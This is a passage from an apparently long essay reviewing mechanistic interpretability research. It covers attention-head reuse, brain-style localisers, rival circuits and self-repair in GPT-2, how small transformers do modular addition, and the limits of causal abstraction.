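This is better evidence that function depends on context than brain scans have provided. Contextualists about the brain have to say what in the context changes a region's function, and here the researchers identified a pattern of activity and produced the change by adding it. Taking the current task into account also reduced their error in predicting a later head's response, by 54% in Gemma but only 5% in Qwen. However, they made each prediction from measurements on the same prompt, so they have not yet predicted what a head will do in a new context. The heads they followed also had little effect individually. Restoring either of two heads to its earlier output reversed less than 2% of the change in the answer.

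The results don't show that a head's basic operation changes. An attention head uses the activity at the current position to determine which earlier positions to draw on. A head that always fetched the requested fact would respond to fact 1 under one instruction and to fact 2 under the other, just as someone who looks up two names in a phone book gets two numbers by the same method.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found heads that fit this description. They translated each head's output into the words it most resembled. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced "cities" when the task was to name a capital and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. Both results fit a single operation, supplying a word for the kind of answer required, whereas a list of contexts would give the head two functions. The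 single operation also lets us predict what the head should do in a third task.

Prompts that describe a task and prompts that only give examples of it shared, on average, 73% of these heads. Adding the heads' average activity from either kind of prompt about capitals to a bare prompt such as "Japan:" made the model more likely to name the capital. Activity from prompts about Japan's currency did not have the same effect, even in the same heads, so the effect depended on what the heads produced as well as which heads they were.

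### Methods borrowed from brain research

Neuroscientists find a person's language regions with a localiser, a short test that compares brain activity in two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading lists of non-words. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used this idea to select units in 18 language models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that removing those units harmed performance on language tests far more than removing random units did. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) similarly compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences and kept the 1% of units whose activity differed most reliably between the two.

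The method has worked less well for reasoning. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. They compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs to find units for reasoning about other minds, and hard sums with easy ones to find units for mathematics. They then removed the top 1% of units.

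Removing the units that a localiser selected did no more damage than removing random units. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most harm. Removing the units selected for mathematics affected answers to questions about other minds more than removing the units selected for those questions. A localiser selects units by their activity, but a part can be active during a task without being necessary for it, as in the earlier example of the rabbit's hippocampus.

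A localiser's results can also depend on how researchers define importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an attempt to separate English from Chinese in 17 models. Removing units selected for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but only five models showed a double dissociation, in which removing units selected for English also harmed English more than Chinese. Using a different measure of importance changed which language seemed separable and how cleanly it separated.

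Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, compared damaged models with human brains. They used activity in six models to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. When they set to zero about 1% of the weights, chosen because they mattered for all three languages, the predictions became 60% less accurate. This is weak evidence for a core that models share with brains, because a model that can barely process text would predict brain activity poorly whatever the lost weights did. In one model, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to 3.8 million. Removing weights chosen for one language is more informative, because it mainly weakened predictions for native speakers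 of that language and left the model largely working.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared the mistakes of damaged language models with those of stroke patients. They used data from about 200 patients to learn to predict the location of brain damage from the kinds of errors a person made, such as saying "goat" for "sheep" or producing a similar-sounding non-word. They then disrupted layers of a model with 13 billion weights, gave it the same tests and used its errors to predict a brain lesion. The predicted lesion matched the lesions of patients with similar errors better than chance in 67% of picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of sentence-completion conditions.

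These predictions did not take into account where they disrupted the model, so disrupting two different layers would give the same predicted lesion if it produced the same errors. The result therefore shows that damaged models can make human-like patterns of errors, and Fridriksson and colleagues accept that this does not imply a shared mechanism.

These methods show more than where a function happens. Han and colleagues took their task groups from brain research, so they didn't have to invent groups after seeing the results. The stroke comparison records which mistakes occur as well as how many. But none of the methods describes the steps by which a model names a picture or completes a sentence.

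### Coarse parts or reused operations

When several tasks depend on the same part of a language model, that part may be too large a unit of analysis and contain a different mechanism for each task, or the tasks may share an operation. The evidence favours the first explanation for some parts and the second for others.

Six tasks may need the same MLP block because the blocks are so large. Each block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so the tasks could use different neurons within the same block. Single neurons are more task-specific than blocks, which supports this explanation. Superposition also supports it, since even a small set of neurons can hold patterns for many tasks.

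Li and Subramani divided blocks into neurons but did not find a stable set of neurons for each task. If a few neurons carried out the model's method of adding, they should matter for most sums, but very few neurons did. Neurons may be the wrong units to study, although sparse features did little better in the one model where Li and Subramani tested them. Or the model may have no single method of adding and may use different rules for different sums.

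Reuse is the better explanation for some attention heads. Name movers copy names, and Yang and colleagues' heads supply a word for the kind of answer required. In both cases researchers described an operation and tested it in more than one way. If a part really is reused, they should be able to predict what it will do in a task they haven't tried. Finding it in another circuit isn't enough, because a part that supplies something every task needs would also appear there.

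Li and Subramani did not analyse what the 14 shared MLP blocks do. Those blocks could contain separate mechanisms for each task, perform a few general operations, or do both.

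## When several circuits or several algorithms fit the same evidence

A circuit that scores well on a task may not be the only one that does, although researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task. If many sets of parts can each reproduce a behaviour, its location is uncertain. A separate problem is that many algorithms may fit the activity of a single circuit, so researchers could know exactly where a behaviour happens and still not know how the system works.

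### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list and test the candidate explanations. They distinguished two strategies for explaining a network:

- In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute.
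- In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and then look for parts of the network whose activity matches the algorithm's intermediate values.

Their main example was a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to turn on when exactly one input is on, as the two devices described earlier do.

The where-then-what method ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept the circuits that never made a mistake. It then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these circuits, and accepted an assignment if every neuron's activity agreed with its gate on all the test data.

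The what-then-where test used activation patching to swap the chosen neurons' activity between runs on different pairs of inputs. For every combination of inputs, the network's output had to match what the algorithm would give if the corresponding value were swapped in the same way.

| Strategy | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Where-then-what | 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each (45,543 in total) |
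| What-then-where | 159 ways of placing just two candidate algorithms in the network |

Both candidate algorithms passed the swapping test, and they were essentially the algorithms of the two devices. One checks that at least one input is on and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is on, then combines the results. Two different accounts of how a single network works therefore passed the test, each at many locations.

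The explanations disagree less than the totals suggest, because some of them barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a similar network. The first two disagree only about what the last neuron would do if both neurons feeding into it were off, which doesn't happen on any of the four possible inputs. In the same network, four formulas passed the swapping test, but all were versions of "at least one input, but not both". Some differed only in which state of a neuron counted as "on".

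Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations that fit it, at least up to four tasks. This gives some reason to hope that fewer explanations will fit language models, which perform many tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why it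 would.

### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 edges in their graph of the model. Nobody could test every subset of so many edges, so they trained a search to choose which ones to keep. The search tried to minimise a weighted sum of four penalties:

penalty = circuit's errors + number of edges kept + success of the edges left out + overlap with an earlier circuit

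They set every edge outside the circuit to zero. The usual way of scoring a circuit leaves those edges carrying activity from a corrupted prompt, so here the circuit had to manage with less help. On the indirect-object task, in which the model has to choose "Mary" over "John", they found these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges kept | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
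| Accuracy of all the other edges without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, pairs of circuits scored between 91% and 100% and shared between 5% and 11% of their edges. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times on the indirect-object task, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one.

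Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against what they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis, the assumption that each of a model's abilities depends on a unique or nearly unique mechanism. They still think the circuits researchers find are meaningful, but regard each as one of many valid options. They also argue mathematically that many valid circuits should exist. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,500. If the effects of edges roughly add up, and there are far more sets of edges than distinguishable effects on the output, some very different sets must have almost the same effect.

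The experiments are good evidence that a circuit's score doesn't show it is the only circuit that fits, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 contains many independent mechanisms for the task. When Chen and colleagues removed circuit A, the model did no better than guessing, even though about 93% of circuit B's edges remained. Either the few shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the model's other remaining edges interfere with B.

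How similar the circuits look also depends on whether we compare their nodes or their connections. The two circuits shared 64% of their nodes, but each used about 70% of the available nodes, so random selections of that size would have shared 54%. The circuits therefore differ mainly in how their nodes connect, and neither localises the task very much at the level of nodes.

Some of the disagreement comes from a lenient test, because a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also tried a different search method with two targets. The least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their edges when circuits had to reproduce the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, but 6.4% when they only had to get the answer right.

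The smallest circuit they found has three edges and gets 86.7% of answers right. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to one late attention head, then to the output. That head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, so in the full model it tends to work against the right answer. The circuit probably succeeds because it leaves out the edges that tell the head where to attend. The head would then attend equally to every word and lower the repeated name's score twice as much as the other name's. This would usually give the right answer, but by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues found in the full model.

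Chen and colleagues describe their rival circuits as already active when the model runs normally. Running a circuit alone can't establish this, because the test disables about 96% of the edges. The test shows that the remaining edges can do the task, but not how much they contribute when the other edges are active.

### Self-repair

Removing part of a language model can change what the other parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a model with 7 billion weights while it recalled facts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the answer, partly making up for the loss. This happened even though the model's training had not switched off parts at random, a method that would favour backups.

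Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If nothing compensates for a missing head, the score should fall by exactly that amount, so they defined:

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

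Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model makes up for 60% of the lost direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing attention heads in several families of models, especially in their later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attributed a substantial part of it, possibly 30%, to a step that rescales the residual stream before the model produces its scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, without any other component taking over the head's function.

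*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured hidden self-repair in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The model normally scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, or 11%. Removing them together with the eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

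They also proved that measurements of single parts in an intact model can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant part. Suppose one part adds to the right answer only when the main part is missing, and another part never does anything. In the intact model, neither contributes to the answer, and removing either one alone changes nothing. The difference appears only after someone removes the main part.

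Gong and colleagues scored each head by how much its importance grew when they removed the main name movers. This score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They then tried other sets of three heads at similar depths, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, and the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. Which heads become important therefore depends on which heads are missing, as well as on how badly the model is disrupted.

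The word "backup" suggests a part that waits until it is needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most such parts are counterweights, which are active all along and work against the part that someone later removes. They asked four models to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They varied the strength of these neurons' signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measured what later parts contributed. They described each later part by a straight line:

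contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. A counterweight has a negative γ. Suppose the main neuron contributes 3, and a counterweight has an "own" value of 0 and a γ of −1. The total is 3 − 1 = 2. Without the main neuron's signal, both contribute nothing, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. The model seems to have repaired a third of the damage, but no part has switched on, and the difference arises because the counterweight has stopped subtracting 1.

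A part that switches on should contribute a steady amount until the signal weakens enough, then contribute more. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at three signal strengths, and the lines also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all seven as counterweights. This fits *Copy Suppression* (2023), which attributes 39% of self-repair on that task to the two negative heads. These heads oppose the name movers, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed.

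For the true-or-false experiment, Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the sample was not random. Counterweights may be rarer elsewhere, and some parts may really switch on. The three heads that didn't follow the rule need another explanation.

### Why "no effect" does not mean "idle"

If ablating a part has no measured effect, the part may be unused. But the ablation may also have weakened another part that opposed it, activated a backup, or left enough other parts to perform the function. The part may also help on some prompts and hurt on others, so that the effects cancel in the average.

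The three-edge circuit is an extreme example. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of its edges from the otherwise complete model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who tested each edge separately would have concluded that none of them mattered. Chen and colleagues describe each edge as dispensable, which is true only while the other two remain.

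A null result is more convincing if it holds when researchers also remove the parts most likely to compensate. Gong and colleagues' method helps to find those parts, but researchers still have to choose which main parts to remove first. As with brain lesions, nobody can test every combination of parts in a large system. Such a test can usually support only the conclusion that removing the part had no effect while certain other parts were working.

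### The same function in different heads

Two circuits can also contain different parts that do the same job. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models stories about objects in boxes. A typical story places the peach in Box 1, continues with "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". Both "peach" and "watch" are correct completions.

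In CodeLlama-13B, they traced one circuit for objects in the opening description and another for objects that someone puts in a box later. Both circuits consist of four groups of attention heads, which work in this order:

1. At the earlier mention of the box number, heads pick up the position of the object named with it.
2. At the box number in the final question, heads look back to the earlier mention and fetch that position.
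3. At the end of the prompt, heads collect the position and pass it on.
4. Later heads attend to the object at that position and raise its score.

The two circuits shared many heads in steps 3 and 4 but very few in steps 1 and 2. Comparing locations alone would suggest that the model links objects to boxes in two different ways.

Tang and colleagues tested this by swapping heads between the circuits. They replaced the description circuit's ten step 1 heads with the 21 from the other circuit, kept the rest of the description circuit, and held all remaining heads at their average activity. They checked whether the described object was still among the model's top two predictions, and repeated the test for each step in both directions. The step 1 heads were the most interchangeable, even though the two circuits shared few of them.

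The circuits also pass on an object's position in the same form. Tang and colleagues identified the activity patterns that carried the position of a described object and found that these patterns worked just as well for an object added later, and vice versa.

This is stronger evidence of degeneracy than the brain scans of people doing sums, because the two groups in those scans may have used different methods. The researchers replaced one set of heads with the other, and the rest of the circuit could use its output. In this model, the function of step 1 was more stable than its location.

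The result is limited because two sets of heads can have interchangeable outputs even if they produce them differently. In a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, the step 2 heads had little overlap and were not interchangeable, so different locations sometimes do indicate different functions. CodeLlama-13B gave the complete contents of the box only 19% of the time, so Tang and colleagues studied prompts on which its first answer was correct.

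### Choosing between explanations

A small circuit is easier to study than a larger rival, but that doesn't make it a better account of the model. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in their networks, and they see little reason to reject a completely different explanation because it includes one extra neuron. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 is a stronger reason to doubt that smaller is better, since it probably gets its answers by a shortcut that the full model doesn't depend on.

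More interventions do reduce the number of explanations that fit. Forcing two neurons off at once would distinguish between some of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted separately, and removing the name movers shows that some heads that had looked irrelevant matter. But all 159 placements of the two algorithms had already passed every swap, which tested only the neurons that each explanation mentioned. A stricter standard, such as full causal abstraction, would also require an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out.

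Researchers could instead accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might be content with any explanation that works. This is reasonable as long as the explanations make the same predictions in every case that matters to that person. The two algorithms for the small network predict the same normal output but different results after damage. Similarly, an account of GPT-2 that left out the backup heads could describe the intact model well, but it would mislead someone who tried to disable the model's ability by removing the name movers.

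The most promising response is to describe the mechanism more abstractly. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same when the components change. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can remain fairly stable during training and across models of different sizes, even when different heads carry it out. The step 1 heads in CodeLlama-13B fit this pattern, because both sets link the object's position to the box number.

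A description can also be too abstract to explain how a network works. "The network turns on when exactly one input is on" is compatible with all 45,702 explanations of the small network, but it only restates the behaviour. A useful description has to omit which parts carry out the computation, but specify the steps in enough detail to make predictions that could fail.

Tang and colleagues studied stories in which someone takes an object out of a box. They found that the models mark the object as removed without tying the mark to a particular box. Erasing the mark at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, whereas erasing it at the box number did not. They therefore predicted that if the hat is in Box 3 and a story reads "Remove the hat from Box 0", the model should wrongly leave the hat out of its answer about Box 3.

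CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of such stories, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Another prediction was that the models would omit an object that someone removed and then put back. CodeLlama-13B did so 62% of the time but the larger model only 1%, so the account is incomplete for that model. Tang and colleagues could not find the circuit that acts on the mark. They made their successful predictions from what the model records about an object, without knowing which heads use that record.

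## Evidence that recovers the algorithm

Tang and colleagues could predict a model's mistakes about boxes because they knew one thing the model records and how it uses that record. A full explanation of how a system computes something needs more information of this kind: the variables the system represents, the operations it performs on them, and the order of those operations. It also lets researchers predict the effect of changing one of the variables.

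A machine that adds two-digit numbers might add the units, set a carry to 1 if the total is 10 or more, and then add the tens and the carry. Anyone who knows this procedure can predict that forcing the carry to 1 while the machine adds 23 and 45 will produce 78 instead of 68. Someone who knows only which component holds the carry can predict that changing that component might make the answer wrong, but not what the wrong answer would be.

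### From information to organisation

Hu and colleagues distinguish several questions that researchers have to answer before they can claim to have found a mechanism. For the adding machine's carry, they would be:

1. **Is the information present?** Someone can read the carry from a component's activity.
2. **Does the system use it?** Changing that activity changes the sum.
3. **What is the component's role?** It might work out the carry, store it or pass it on.
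4. **How are the roles organised?** The carry depends on the units and feeds into the tens.

Each answer needs its own evidence. Hu and colleagues cite findings that language models encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy in reading a property is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. They recommend getting from use to role by stating the supposed operation in advance and predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. Researchers can get from role to organisation by disturbing particular paths between parts and measuring the intermediate quantities. Hu and colleagues don't intend this as a fixed sequence, since a later result may show that researchers had been studying the wrong kind of part.

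Ablation and activation patching usually answer only the second question. The best-known attempt to answer all four for a trained network involves a very simple kind of arithmetic.

### How a small transformer adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Hours on a clock face add the same way, with 12 in place of 113. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

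Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. It treats each number a as a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, determines how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The computation has four stages:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of wa and wb, which are the coordinates of the two points.
2. Combine them to get the coordinates of the sum:

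   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

The score in stage 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because going once round the circle leads back to the same point.

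On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each step is 30 degrees, so adding 8 and 6 starts with the angles 240 and 180 degrees. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. Stage 2 gives a cosine of (−0.5 × −1) − (−0.87 × 0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87 × −1) + (−0.5 × 0) = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. In stage 3, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

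With 113 numbers on the circle and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the next number up would total about −2.

### The evidence for the algorithm

Another method could produce the same sums, so Nanda and colleagues looked for signs of this one at each stage. The network's representations of the input numbers contained significant amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those. The output weights picked out ten patterns in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas in stage 2 accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in those patterns. Of the 512 neurons, 433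 closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the network's loss, an error score that falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability.

| Change | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with the fitted formulas | Rose by 3% |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the neurons' activity | Fell by 50% |
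| Remove only those ten patterns | Rose to worse than random guessing |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the output | Rose considerably |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the output | Fell by 70% |

Several of these ablations remove terms of a formula instead of physical components. Each frequency is spread over many neurons, so nobody would have thought of removing a frequency without a hypothesis about the algorithm. The hypothesis also predicts that removing everything outside the formula should not harm performance, and doing so improved it.

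The account also explained the "grokking" seen in networks like this one, which first memorise the training examples and only much later, and suddenly, begin to answer new ones correctly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the network built up the algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while its answers to new sums remained poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised.

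The evidence is weakest for the second stage, which requires multiplication. A neuron in this network can only add up its weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Attention can help to multiply because it scales one quantity by another. Nanda and colleagues established the neurons' contribution largely by fitting formulas to their activity, much as Hodgkin and Huxley fitted curves to their measurements, and the formulas described 79 of the neurons less well. The study therefore answers Hu and colleagues' question about organisation for the network as a whole, but leaves some doubt about how the second stage performs its role.

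### Clocks and pizzas

That middle stage can apparently work in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In another, attention gave every position the same fixed weight, so it could not help with multiplication. Both networks got every answer right and placed the numbers on circles.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they named the clock. The other network used a method they called the pizza, which starts by averaging the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the points for 8 and 6 are at 240 and 180 degrees, so their midpoint is inside the circle at 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the position of 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through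 the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

For a single circle, the two methods score a possible answer c differently:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre, so the factor is zero and the method fails. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

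This difference gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the methods apart. When they restricted the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. That network's accuracy also fell to zero for pairs of numbers at certain distances from each other, while the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on distance.

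The two methods leave many networks unexplained. When Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with varying amounts of attention, only 34% of those that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

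Other researchers now doubt that clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of networks and examined two that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the total input to each neuron before it replaces negative values with zero. In both the clock and pizza networks, these inputs formed a filled disc, as they would if the network had added the two points together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that both designs use the same algorithm and that the clock does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proposed a single, more abstract description of these networks, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates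 and several frequencies together identify it, roughly as the Chinese Remainder Theorem identifies a number from its remainders.

Much of the earlier evidence is compatible with this. Nanda and colleagues' clearest measurements were of what the output weights pick out from the neurons' outputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the neurons' inputs. A network could first add the two points, and its neurons could then convert the result into the point for the sum. The networks still differ in degree. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the distance between the two numbers has no influence on the right answer's score, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. Whether the two networks use the same algorithm depends on how finely the algorithm is described.

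The circular representation has held up better than any account of the intermediate step, so researchers are surer of the variables these networks use than of the operations that connect them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition that found this representation. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a model that produces its answer as an image.

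### Causal abstraction

Modular addition was unusually easy to check because the hypothesis consisted of exact formulas. Causal abstraction is a general method for comparing a hypothesised algorithm with a network. It requires a mapping from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network, and a set of interventions that should have matching effects on both.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

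- B₁ records whether the first pair match.
- B₂ records whether the second pair match.
- The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are the same.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that implements this algorithm. It represents the shapes in the first pair as numbers, x₁ and x₂. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. Both neurons output zero if the shapes match, and otherwise one is positive. Together, the two neurons correspond to B₁, and another two correspond to B₂.

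To test the mapping, a researcher can swap values between runs:

1. Give the network two mismatched pairs. It answers "yes".
2. Give it an input whose first pair match, and store the activity of the two neurons for B₁.
3. Repeat the first run with the stored activity in place of the original.

In the algorithm, B₁ now records a match and B₂ a mismatch, so the answer should change to "no". The network's answer does change to "no". Méloux and colleagues used this kind of activation patching to test algorithms in their small networks. Researchers report the percentage of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

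*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm is not enough to locate the algorithm's variables. The mapping between them must also assign each variable its own separate set of network parts. A causal abstraction that meets this condition specifies both an algorithm and its location in the network, and it answers all four of Hu and colleagues' questions if the mapping is sound.

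Trained networks rarely divide into parts this neatly. When Geiger and others studied a network that had learned the shapes task from examples, they could not find sets of neurons that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They did find a match after rotating the layer's activity, that is, treating weighted combinations of neurons as the parts. They trained the rotation so that as many swaps as possible gave the result the algorithm predicts, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the network and how much from the search for a mapping.

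### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the mapping could be any reversible function instead of just a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under certain assumptions. The main ones are:

- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
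- Every possible answer can result from some state of each layer.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

A complicated enough mapping can make every swap succeed even if the network doesn't run the algorithm. The mapping can recover the input from a layer's activity, run the algorithm itself, and then select a state that makes the network give the predicted answer.

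Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings in practice. On the shapes task, the mappings reached over 80% success in a network with random weights. On the indirect-object task, they reached 100% in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. As with Wang and Veitch's edits to random attention heads, a powerful enough search can succeed in a way that depends little on what the model normally does. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar worry, arguing that under a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

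One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the indirect-object task, linear mappings succeeded almost perfectly only in a fully trained model, and their success followed the model's progress fairly closely. But this restriction makes sense only if networks encode their variables linearly, and some don't. For instance, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's position in the size of an activation pattern and its identity in the pattern's direction. In 2025, however, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encoded non-linearly.

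*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also mislead, because they can link features that have no causal connection in the model and so imitate a variable in the hypothesised algorithm. A somewhat more flexible mapping could make the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Another reply is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to find it. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe such a mapping as an extreme form of overfitting. A mapping they trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names. Their mappings did work on new examples that closely resembled the old ones, so the test inputs need to differ substantially from the training inputs. Geiger and colleagues also argue that we should judge these questions by how well an explanation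 generalises and predicts.

Researchers can also try the same kind of mapping on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there, its success on the trained network isn't evidence of what training produced. Without such checks, a high percentage of successful swaps doesn't even answer the second of Hu and colleagues' questions, whether the network uses the information.

This objection is much weaker against the account of modular addition because that account had so few numbers to adjust. After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues fitted only one weight for each, and the resulting formula explained 95% of the variation in more than 1.4 million output scores.

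### Sparse features

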